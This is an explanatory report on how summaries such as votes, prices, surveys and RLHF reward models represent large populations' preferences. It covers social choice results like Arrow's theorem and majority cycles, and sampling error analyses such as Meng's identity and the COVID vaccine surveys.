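# Summarising the preferences of very large populations as signals for setting objectives

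## What does it mean to summarise a population's preferences?

Governments, companies and AI developers often have to act on what very large numbers of people want. None of them can work from a full record of those preferences, so they use summaries such as vote totals, indices, prices or scores. Economists and political theorists have long argued over whether such a summary can represent the wishes of millions of people who disagree and change their minds. AI developers faced the same question more recently, when they began to train their systems on human judgements of what counts as a good answer.

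Most of the theory comes from the field of social choice. *Social choice theory* (List, 2013) describes the field as a cluster of models about turning individual inputs, such as votes or judgements, into collective outputs.

### Profiles, rules and signals

A *preference profile* is the full record of what every person in a population prefers over every option. Voting theorists usually write it as a list of rankings, one per voter, as in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026). If it does not matter who holds which ranking, a table showing the share of the population that holds each possible ranking is enough. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses such a table but warns that collecting it in full often costs too much.

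Rankings express *ordinal* preferences, such as tea over coffee, while *cardinal* preferences also include how much more someone prefers one option to another. Calculating *average utility*, the mean benefit of an option across a population, requires cardinal preferences and the assumption that one person's benefit is comparable with another's.

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or score. Different rules can give different results from the same profile. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, have a small example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. Under the Borda count, an option earns two points from each voter who puts it first and one from each who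 puts it second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Under instant-runoff voting, the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes pass to those voters' next choice. C goes out, and A beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, a method that works from head-to-head majorities, puts B on top. So each option wins under one of the three rules, though no voter has changed their mind. (The majorities here run in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A, which is the sort of trouble behind Arrow's impossibility theorem.)

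A *signal* is a short summary of a profile, and a decision-maker acts on that summary. It may be one number, a few numbers, a ranking or a short text. An *objective* is the goal that the decision-maker then pursues. A city council might use a passenger survey as its signal and shorter waits for buses as its objective. If a developer trains an AI system to score as highly as possible on a measure of what people like, that measure is both the signal and the objective.

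### The size of a full profile

The research bureau ProDemos launched the StemWijzer, an online voting aid, for the Dutch general election of October 2025. It reduces thousands of pages of party manifestos to 30 statements, according to Dutch News' *Stemwijzer launched to guide voters through electoral jungle* (2025). Users agree or disagree with each statement and get a percentage match with every party. People completed the StemWijzer more than 9.1 million times before the 2023 election, according to ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025).

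Thirty agree-or-disagree statements allow 2³⁰ combinations of answers, or about 1.07 billion. The Netherlands had 13.6 million eligible voters in 2025, so even if each had held a different combination of views, they would have covered only about 1.3 per cent of the possibilities. These answers also leave out how strongly anyone feels and whether a view on one statement depends on the outcome of another.

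The standard unit for such quantities is the bit. One bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and picking one possibility out of N takes log₂ N bits. Naming a favourite among ten options takes about 3.3 bits, while ranking all ten takes about 21.8, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders. With a hundred options, a favourite takes about 6.6 bits and a full ranking about 525. For m options, the number of bits per person grows roughly as log m for a favourite and as m log m for a ranking. The difference matters in practice because, as de Panafieu and colleagues note, some rules, such as the Borda count, can require every voter's whole ranking.

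A Dutch voter's thirty answers carry up to 30 bits of information. The ballot paper listed 1,166 candidates, so a vote carried at most about 10 bits. Officials then used the 10.6 million valid votes to allocate 150 seats.

All these figures are upper limits. If most people hold one of a few common sets of views, a good code can record their answers in far fewer bits.

### Reconstructing a profile and supporting a decision

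People may use a summary to reconstruct what everyone wants, or only to make one good decision. For setting objectives, the *fidelity* that matters is how close the decision made from the signal comes to the decision that the full profile of preferences would support.

Whether a summary of a population's preferences is adequate depends on the rule used to make the decision. Suppose that a town of 10,000 voters holds a referendum on a swimming pool and 5,200 vote in favour. The tally is nearly useless for reconstructing the voters' preferences, because it doesn't show who wants the pool, how strongly, or what they think about anything else. But if the council's rule is to follow the majority, the tally is all it needs, and knowing every voter's full preferences would not change the decision. If the council instead wants the highest average utility, it also needs to know how much each side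 would gain or lose. If each supporter would gain one unit of benefit and each opponent would lose two, the pool would leave the town worse off by 4,400 units, and the council could not learn this from the tally.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which a list of numbers describes each option's features and a matching list of weights describes each person's tastes. To get a person's utility from an option, multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. Each person answers one question, which of two options is better. This is called a *pairwise comparison*, and it gives one bit of information. The paper proves that, with enough people, these answers are sufficient to find an option whose average utility is as close to the best as one likes. This is because average utility in the model depends only on the average of everyone's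 weights, which can be estimated from the answers.

Asking each person to make one comparison does not reveal how tastes are spread across a population. A population made up of two equal camps with opposite tastes would divide half and half on any pair of options, and so would one whose tastes are spread evenly in every direction. Single answers therefore cannot distinguish a polarised society from a merely varied one, which leaves a decision-maker who cares about inequality between people without the information they need. Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of tastes, and so to tell the two populations apart.

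The result depends on the strong assumptions that utility adds up across features in this simple way and that the researcher can find a pair of options for any contrast in tastes that seems worth testing. A real survey may not meet either assumption. Still, the result suggests that a summary can be a good guide to action even when it discards nearly all the information about a population's preferences.

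Reconstruction also requires someone to decide which features of the profile to keep when a summary can't keep them all. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, studied how to reduce a large collection of rankings to a small one, and concluded that no single standard of faithfulness applies, because the right trade-off depends on what the summary is for. A small collection can always preserve, in proportion, how often each option appears near the top, but for some profiles no small collection can do the same for how often each option beats each other option.

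### Votes, prices and reward scores

In a vote, people choose among options that somebody else has listed, and officials count the choices under a rule fixed in advance. To build a public index of well-being, a statistical office might combine survey answers on health, income and housing into one figure. That figure depends heavily on the weights, which determine how much housing must improve to make up for worse health. Both signals are public, and people can argue about the rules behind them.

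A market price summarises people's wishes without anyone asking about them. A baker who sells out of rye bread every morning at €4 and throws away white bread at €3 will bake more rye or charge more for it, without needing to know anything about the customers or their reasons. But inferring what people want from what they do can go wrong. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone eating Doritos whenever there are some in the house. The person may well prefer to eat something healthier but give in when the bag is there.

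The newest of these signals is the *reward model*, which developers use to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Annotators* see a prompt and two possible responses, and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many of these comparisons so that it gives any response a single score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

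To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It ties the chance that someone prefers response A to response B to the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the chance that an annotator picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same chance, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to get scores from annotators' choices. If 80 per cent of annotators pick A, the best-fitting scores differ by about 1.39.

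However, a figure of 73 per cent can describe two different groups. Every annotator might lean mildly towards A, or 73 per cent might be certain of A and the rest equally certain of B. The formula gives both groups the same scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard practice treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgement, which suits the first group much better than the second.

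*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *alignment system* for anything that tries to bring the future into line with what people want, including governments, firms and AI systems. Such a system has to sense what people want, identify the actions open to it, predict their effects, assess those effects against people's wishes, and carry out the best action. A democratic government senses what people want through elections and polls, and a firm does so through sales figures and market research. The government's legislature considers possible laws and commissions studies of their effects, and its executive carries out the laws that pass. In RLHF, the system senses what people want through annotators' comparisons. Prediction and assessment are combined into one step, because the reward model scores the response itself and takes no account of what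 happens after somebody reads it.

The description is idealised. It counts firms as alignment systems only on the assumption, which Konya and colleagues state, that firms maximise profit by serving consumers' wishes. They also point out that purchases directly reveal only wishes to own a thing or have a service available, and that people do not make every purchase deliberately. They take no position on which aggregation rule to use. In their account, the signal has the same place in a parliament, a company or a training run. It sits between the people and the assessment of what to do, so whatever it leaves out cannot affect the choice.

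### Populations and questions without end

So far the profile has been fixed. In most real cases it is *open-ended*, meaning that new people arrive, new questions come up, and people change their minds. Konya and colleagues describe it as a table with a row for every living person and a column for every statement about the future that someone might care about. Births and deaths change the rows, the number of columns has no obvious limit, and the entries change as people learn and grow older.

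They also calculated how much of such a table people could fill in. Suppose every person on Earth contributed one statement, and everyone then spent a year without sleep judging other people's statements at ten seconds each. Each person would judge about three million of the roughly eight billion statements. That would fill 0.04 per cent of the table, and finishing it would take more than 30 lifetimes.

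If new people may arrive later, a summary of a population's preferences must contain more than the current decision requires. Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet (2026), in *Voting Compilation Revisited*, observe that for a decision already closed, the smallest sufficient summary under almost any voting rule is just the name of the winner. That is no longer enough if more votes can come in. Suppose two people have voted for a and one for b, and the clerk records only that a is ahead. Two more people then vote for b, so b wins 3–2. But the clerk's note would also fit three early votes for a and none for b, in which case a would have won 3–2. The clerk therefore needed the counts to determine the winner.

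AI developers train reward models on a sparse set of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues list three ways in which users then apply these models beyond that data: to responses that no annotator saw, to prompts that nobody tested, and to people outside the group of annotators.

How much an incomplete table matters depends on the decisions it has to support. A parliament makes a few lasting laws at a time, so it can focus, as Konya and colleagues suggest, on wishes that are stable, widely shared and possible to address through legislation. An AI agent might take millions of actions a minute, some affecting one person and some affecting everyone. Its developers therefore need the widest possible range of wishes, including those that divide people, and supporting good decisions starts to look a lot like reconstructing the whole profile. Konya and colleagues leave open one way to do this. If people's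 wishes follow a limited number of patterns, a finite set of answers might be enough to fill in the rest of an endless table.

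## Is there a collective preference to summarise?

A vote or a score can accurately report a population's preference only if the population has one. Individuals have preferences, even if these are hard to collect, but it is less clear that a population has a preference of its own. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when each person's ranking of the three is consistent.

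### A cycle among three voters

In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, Ingham (2013) imagines a country at war that can escalate, pull out or carry on as before. Suppose there are three voters, each representing a different common view.

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Escalate | Pull out | Carry on |
| Dove | Pull out | Carry on | Escalate |
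| Centrist | Carry on | Escalate | Pull out |

Escalating beats pulling out by two votes to one, with only the dove opposed. Pulling out beats carrying on, with only the centrist opposed. But carrying on beats escalating, with the dove and the centrist in favour. This is a *majority cycle*. Whichever policy the government chooses, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative. There is therefore no policy that the majority wants, even if a poll records all three rankings without error.

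Cycles can be more lopsided when there are more options. If ten people rank ten options, and each person's ranking starts one place further along the same circular list than the previous person's, every option loses by nine votes to one to the option before it on that list.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might simply be a bad rule. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet, and looked for rules that meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form:

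- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to hold.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
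- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five once there are three or more options and a finite group of at least two people.

One proof uses the cycle itself. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking follows it whenever its members agree. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Now split a decisive group in two. Let one half rank the options A, B, C, the other half B, C, A, and everyone outside the group C, A, B. Both halves put B above C, so the collective ranking must as well. A then has to stand either above C or below B. But only the first half prefers A to C, and only the second half prefers B to A, so one half has prevailed against everybody else. By independence, it would prevail on that pair whatever people thought of the third option, and a further step extends its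 power to every pair. Every decisive group of two or more therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeated splitting ends with a dictator. (In an infinite population the splitting need never end.)

Most critics of the theorem object to independence. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, adapts an example about a reception where the caterer will serve only one drink. Five guests from a business school rank beer first and coffee second, while four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. With six drinks on the list, the Borda count gives five points for first place and none for last, so coffee beats beer 40 to 25. The caterer then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business guests rank all four just below beer, and the theologians rank them below even beer. Beer now wins 61 to 56, although nobody has changed how they rank beer against coffee.

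A rule that breaks independence thus gives some power to whoever writes the list of options. This makes it awkward to present the result as the guests' collective ranking, because the caterer partly determined it. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one collective ranking without giving up at least one of his conditions, though it doesn't show that group decisions usually go wrong.

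### Riker's case against a popular will

William Riker, an American political scientist, drew a much broader conclusion in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). By populism he meant the view that policy should be whatever the people collectively want. He held that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

Dowding finds two arguments in the book. The first, which starts from Arrow, is that if different rules pick different winners from the same preferences, and no neutral test shows which rule is correct, the result depends on the rule as well as on the voters. The second is that votes can be manipulated. A chairman can choose the options or the order of voting, and voters can misreport their rankings. The theologians could get coffee back, by 56 points to 45, if they falsely ranked beer below the spirits. Riker argued that because an observer sees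 only the ballots, nobody can know whether a result reflects voters' sincere preferences. He called such results arbitrary, meaning that they need not match any true collective preference, not that they are random.

Riker still supported elections because they let voters remove bad officials, which he thought was all they needed to do. Ingham objects that this standard is too weak. Under some system, for example, an incumbent might lose only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice then all come up six. The system meets Riker's standard because removal is possible, yet the incumbent has no reason to care what voters think. Explaining what is wrong with it requires saying how officials should respond to people's preferences, which brings back the question Riker wanted to drop.

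Coleman and Ferejohn (1986), in *Democracy and social choice*, answered him with a different argument. As Mackie (2009) explains it in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, a populist can treat a vote as imperfect evidence about something that exists independently of it, such as the common good, and need not hold that voting defines the general will. The vote might narrow the answer to a range, and some questions might have no right answer.

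Condorcet supplied the mathematics for this view. Suppose that one of two options is correct and that each voter, judging independently, has a 55 per cent chance of picking it. The majority in a group of 101 voters is then right about 84 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. If each voter instead has a 45 per cent chance, large majorities are almost always wrong. Voters who all rely on the same newspaper provide far less evidence than the same number of independent voters.

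Mackie thinks this reply corrects Riker's picture of populism but does not answer his main attack. If cycles and manipulation could make a vote produce any result, the result would not be good evidence of anything, even if voters were well informed. How often cycles and manipulation have this effect depends a great deal on what people are voting about.

### One dimension and several

Suppose five legislators are choosing a tax rate, and their ideal rates are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Each likes a rate less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The middle legislator's ideal, 20 per cent, then beats every other rate in a majority vote, because the three legislators at 20 or below prefer it to anything higher, and the three at 20 or above prefer it to anything lower. A summary of this population therefore needs only the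 median.

Condorcet's cycle cannot arise here, because its three options cannot be lined up so that every voter's preferences are single-peaked (Morreau, 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). In the war example, one voter ranks the middle option worst whichever option is placed there, and a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options worst.

When options differ in more than one respect, there is usually no option that beats or ties with all others, even if everyone's preferences have a single peak. In Ingham's example of a legislature dividing a budget among three uses, such an option almost never exists, and where one does, a tiny change in someone's preferences can destroy it. This is because some majority can nearly always accept a loss on what its members care less about in return for a gain on what they care about more.

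McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved the stronger result that, under fairly weak assumptions, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other, including points that everyone likes less than the starting point. An example with three people sharing €90 shows how. They begin with €30 each, care only about their own share, and may leave money unspent.

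| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €30 | €30 | €30 | |
| First vote | €35 | €35 | €0 | Ann, Ben |
| Second vote | €36 | €0 | €5 | Ann, Cara |
| Third vote | €0 | €6 | €6 | Ben, Cara |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and after three votes everybody has less than at the start.

Mackie stresses that the voters in this example never look ahead. Voters who foresee the next proposal can refuse the first step. Theorists expect such voters to choose from the "uncovered set", the options that can defeat any other either directly or through one intermediate vote. Mackie cites a reanalysis of earlier laboratory experiments in which this set correctly predicted 93 per cent of majority decisions. The set is usually small and near the centre of opinion, although Mackie concedes that it can be very large when people are only dividing money.

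Mackie also disputes that cycles are common. Older estimates assumed that every possible ranking is equally likely, which makes cycles as frequent as possible. If rankings depart slightly from that assumption, cycles become rarer as the electorate grows. Studies of real voters found that cycles were absent or trivial and that the usual voting rules mostly agreed. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie examined the historical cases in which Riker and his followers alleged manipulation, and argued that none of the allegations holds up. Dowding, who defends part of Riker's theory, calls this the finest part of the book.

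Ingham is less persuaded, arguing that Mackie confuses a cycle in people's preferences with a legislature that keeps changing its decision. A committee can stick to one policy while a majority prefers another, so stable outcomes don't prove that cycles are absent. The surveys of real voters covered short lists of options, while the theorems about budgets concern infinitely many.

Both can be right about their own cases. A majority winner probably exists when a large electorate chooses among a few candidates, and a good poll can find it. But when a government sets dozens of tax rates and spending levels, a majority would probably prefer some other package to whichever one it chose. Some packages are still clearly nearer the centre of opinion than others, which Riker did not concede.

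### Adding strength of preference

Nobody at the reception was asked how much a drink mattered to them. Dowding thinks this is the real problem, because a ranking doesn't show whether someone mildly dislikes beer or refuses to drink alcohol at all. Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose. According to List, he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

As Baccelli (2022) recounts in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that letting people report cardinal preferences does not remove Arrow's impossibility if their scales cannot be compared. Suppose Ann gets 3 units of benefit from a new library and 1 from a gym, while Ben gets 2 from the library and 3 from the gym. The library has the higher total, 5 against 4. But units of benefit have no natural size. If Ben reports in units a tenth as large, his figures become 20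 and 30, and the gym wins by 31 to 23, though his preferences haven't changed.

Comparing utilities between people does avoid Arrow's impossibility. If a planner can compare the size of one person's gain with another's loss, adding up utilities meets the rest of Arrow's conditions, with independence restated in terms of people's utilities for the two options. If the planner can compare only how well off people are, *maximin* meets them by preferring the option whose worst-off person is better off. The two rules can differ sharply on who should benefit, so allowing comparisons doesn't settle which rule to use.

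Most social choice theorists now say that a planner can avoid comparisons between people by giving up independence, as the Borda count does. Baccelli replies that giving up independence lets some of these comparisons back in. The Borda count seems to do this, because it treats one place in my ranking as worth exactly one place in yours.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi had reached a sum of utilities by another route in 1955. He considered lotteries, such as an even chance of a new clinic or nothing, and he made three assumptions. Each person ranks lotteries consistently, in the sense that some utility function represents the ranking by its expected value. The ranking made on society's behalf is consistent in the same way. And if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. It follows that, apart from a constant, the social value of any option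 x must take the form

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

where each u is one person's utility and each w is that person's weight. If society must also favour an option that someone prefers and nobody opposes, every weight can be positive.

Under the indifference assumption, social value depends only on the list of individual utilities. Both social value and individual utilities are linear in the probabilities of a lottery, so social value must be a linear function of the utilities, which means a weighted sum. This result does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi took one fixed set of preferences and did not ask how the weights should change if those preferences changed.

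The theorem does not determine the weights. If Ben's utility scale doubles and his weight halves, every social ranking stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides what counts as an equal benefit to two people. One common fix sets each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, but then someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream counts as having as much at stake as someone choosing between treatment and death.

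The assumption about society's consistency is also open to doubt. If Ann and Ben need the same kidney equally, an equally weighted sum gives the same score to giving it to Ann, giving it to Ben and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, an objection the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people who disagree about a policy often disagree about what it will do.

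The average utility that Ge and colleagues recover from single comparisons has this additive form, with equal weights. Their statistical result shows how to estimate the average once people's utilities share a scale, but it cannot provide that scale.

### Whether preferences are the right input

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the starting point for AI systems, which this report has so far assumed. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and that a single utility function may not capture even one person's values. A total of such preferences may therefore not reflect welfare, or what is morally acceptable. The total is also intractable to optimise, the paper argues, and people can gain by misreporting, as the theologians did. The paper also criticises developers for confusing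 which answer someone likes better overall with which answer an assistant ought to give. Someone may like a flattering answer better overall and still think that an honest assistant ought not to give it, and asking which answer is better doesn't separate the two judgements.

They propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Any one aggregation then matters less, because different systems could follow different standards, but the problem remains, since three groups can disagree in a circle about standards just as they can about wars. The proposal works best where people agree about what a role requires even if they disagree about much else, as patients of every political view may agree on what makes a good nurse.

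In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the complaint to institutions. They trace how a wish for meaningful connection turns into engagement figures for a recommender system, then daily active users for a company, then quarterly revenue for a market. They argue that this can happen because preferences lump values together with impulse, addiction and social pressure. A record of someone choosing career over family looks the same whether they did it out of ambition or fear of what others think. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons, which is where a discussion could start. It can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another group does the reverse, but not that the first cares about finding the truth and the second about human dignity.

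Edelman and colleagues instead propose *thick models of value*, structured descriptions of what people care about and why. Such a model should separate lasting values from passing wants, represent shared values, and carry over to new situations. They compare it to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what they say. They find plain written principles, such as the constitutions that some AI developers use, too loose for this purpose. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

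Harsanyi defended a principle he called preference autonomy, under which a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. Defenders of preferences can argue that any other test puts a planner's judgement in place of the person's own, and a planner for millions of people will know little about most of them. On this view, preferences are the least paternalistic evidence available. People can also contest a record of their choices more easily than an expert's theory of what those choices meant.

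Harsanyi's own position shows a weakness in the defence. He wanted to correct preferences for factual mistakes and exclude those based on sadism or envy. Edelman and colleagues observe that every such correction brings in a moral judgement from outside the preferences. But their own approach requires more of these judgements. They want to keep what most people would recognise as a legitimate value, and a majority may fail to recognise the values of a small religious group. It is probably fairest to let people decide which of their own preferences should count. Someone whose smart pantry keeps buying Doritos can say they would rather it stopped, which is also a preference, and a more considered one than the preference inferred from what is on their shelf.

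### Fact, procedure or compromise

These disagreements affect how to read a signal. In the town whose residents voted for a swimming pool by 5,200 to 4,800, someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises, and some way of comparing benefits, believes there is a fact about whether the pool raises average utility. The tally is then rough evidence about that fact. Interviews with 500 well-chosen residents about how much they would gain or lose might give a better estimate, which should come with a margin of error. Coleman and Ferejohn also treat a vote as evidence, though perhaps about the common good instead of average utility.

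If there is no collective preference, the tally estimates nothing, and its authority has to come from the procedure, in which everyone had one vote and the council fixed the rule before it knew who would win. An accurate survey of 500 people could not replace the referendum, because the other 9,500 would have had no say.

Mackie's idea that the result of a vote should be near the centre of opinion, and the negotiated standards of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, suggest a more modest use for the signal. The council may only need a plan that nearly everyone can accept, such as a smaller pool with a cap on the cost to each household. Several plans might do, so the signal doesn't have to identify the best one, as long as it shows whether some group would find a plan intolerable, as the theologians found beer. A total or an average usually hides this.

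## How many people, and how many questions, must be sampled?

Interviewing 500 residents about the swimming pool would cost far less than asking all 10,000. Pollsters routinely describe countries of several hundred million people with only 1,000 interviews. This works if the people who answer are a random sample, but it can fail badly if people choose for themselves whether to answer. A planner who faces thousands of possible decisions also has to sample questions, because nobody can answer them all.

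### Random samples

Suppose a pollster picks n people at random, asks each a yes-or-no question, and gets an answer from all of them. If a share p of the population would say yes, the share in the sample varies from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95 per cent of samples land within two standard deviations of the truth, a distance that pollsters call the margin of error. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, which happens when opinion divides evenly, the margin is at most

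2 × √(1/(4n)) = 1/√n

For a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is 3.2 percentage points. The formula does not include the size of the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for any size of pot if the cook has stirred it well. The margin does shrink a little when the sample is a large part of the population. For a random sample of 1,000 from a town of 10,000, it is 3.0 points.

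Greater precision soon becomes expensive, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. In the pool referendum, 52 per cent voted yes. With 500 random interviews, the margin is 4.4 points, and nearly one sample in five would fail to show a majority for the pool. The council would need 2,000 interviews to halve the margin to 2.2 points.

### Meng's identity

Few surveys get an answer from everyone approached, and many online forms accept answers from anyone who chooses to respond. Meng derived a formula for the resulting error.

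Give each person two numbers. G is the person's opinion, 1 for yes and 0 for no. R is 1 if the person's answer reaches the data and 0 if it doesn't. The average of R is then f, the fraction of the population that answers. Multiplying R by G keeps the opinions of those who answered and sets everyone else's to zero, so the average answer in the data is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the true average gives

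error = [average(R × G) − f × average(G)] / f

The bracket is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation, ρ, times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of opinion is σ. That of R, which is always 0 or 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between whether people answer and what their opinions are. The middle term falls to zero as f approaches 1. If everyone agrees, σ is zero and a single answer is enough. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any data set in which people report their opinions truthfully.

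Suppose the council posts a form online, and 1,140 supporters of the pool and 860 opponents fill it in. That is 21.9 per cent of supporters and 17.9 per cent of opponents, a gap nobody would notice. Among those who answer, 57 per cent are in favour, compared with 52 per cent of the whole population. In the formula, ρ is 0.05, the middle term is 2 and σ is 0.5, and their product is the five-point error. A random sample of only 100 people would typically have about as large an error as these 2,000 answers.

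The formula also shows why the error of a small random sample does not depend on population size. In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population. The middle term is about √(N/n) when the sample is small, so N cancels and leaves σ/√n. When people choose whether to answer, ρ does not necessarily shrink as the population grows. The error is then ρ × √(N − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, and for a given ρ this ratio is higher in larger countries. Meng calls this the law of large populations.

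### When 2.3 million answers are worth 400

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election, which had about 232 million eligible voters. As a rough guess, Meng supposes that the polls in the last weeks reached up to 1 per cent of them, or 2.3 million people. Assume that opinion was evenly split, and that 0.95 per cent of Donald Trump's supporters answered compared with 1.05 per cent of everyone else. The correlation is then 0.005 in size, and the error is

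0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. A random sample has a standard error of 0.5/√n, which equals 0.025 when n is about 400. An analyst who mistook the 2.3 million answers for a random sample would report a margin of less than 0.07 points, when a fair one would be about five. As Meng puts it, "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The correlation of 0.005 is a realistic figure, which Meng estimated by comparing a large online election survey with the actual results.

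In general, the data are worth a random sample of about f/((1 − f)ρ²) people. For a large population, that gives:

| Share of population answering | Worth if ρ = 0.005 | Worth if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 |
| 10% | 4,400 | 44 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 400 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 1,600 |

Very large data sets can still be the better choice. Meng compared a 1 per cent random survey, in which 60 per cent of those approached respond, with administrative records covering 80 per cent of US voters. The records are probably more accurate if selection into them is no worse than in the 2016 election survey. Meng would no longer be confident of this if the records covered only half the voters.

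Pollsters try to correct a skewed sample by weighting, which means counting members of under-represented groups more heavily. This helps to the extent that people who answer resemble the people in their group who don't. But the weights are estimates, and Meng argues that they almost never bring ρ down to the level of a random sample. Measuring ρ requires an outside record of the truth, such as an election result, because the data include only people who answered.

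### The vaccine surveys

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept such a record by counting vaccinations. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the CDC's count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Overestimate in May 2021 |
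|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to households on a census list | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | Panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

*Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (Harvard Gazette, 2021) reports that by the end of May the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70 per cent, when the CDC's figure was 53. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the survey's quarter of a million weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would. Axios–Ipsos reported much wider margins of error, which included the CDC's figure in ten waves out of eleven. The CDC's count may also be inaccurate, but an error of 5 per cent would still leave the Facebook survey 14 to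 20 points too high.

Education explains part of the error. People with no more than a high-school education made up 39 per cent of adults but only 21 per cent of the Facebook sample after weighting, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. But the Census survey weighted for education and race and was still far off. To separate weighting from recruitment, Bradley and colleagues took one wave of Axios–Ipsos data and weighted it only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey mainly did. The result was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey at that time was 11 points too high, so recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos gave tablets to panel members who had no internet at home. Only 21 of them were in that wave, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point.

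Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure. Facebook's partners had advised using their survey for comparisons over time and between places, not for national totals, but the survey also exaggerated the rise in vaccination.

An agency could count vaccinations, but there is rarely an official count of preferences. The same surveys asked unvaccinated people whether they were willing to have the vaccine. In late March the results of the two largest surveys differed by an average of 8.5 percentage points across the states, and by as much as 16, with no official count of willingness to show which was closer.

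### Many decisions at once

So far this section has considered a single question, but a council makes hundreds of decisions. One old solution is to draw a committee by lot and let it vote on everything. In *Representative Committees of Peers*, Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020) compared this with holding a referendum on every issue. They counted how often a decision goes against someone's wishes, over all people and all yes-or-no issues. If a single person drawn at random decides everything, this count is, on average, at most twice as high as with referendums. For a committee of three that decides by majority, it is at most 1.316 times as high, and for k members the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The guarantee holds for any number of voters and issues.

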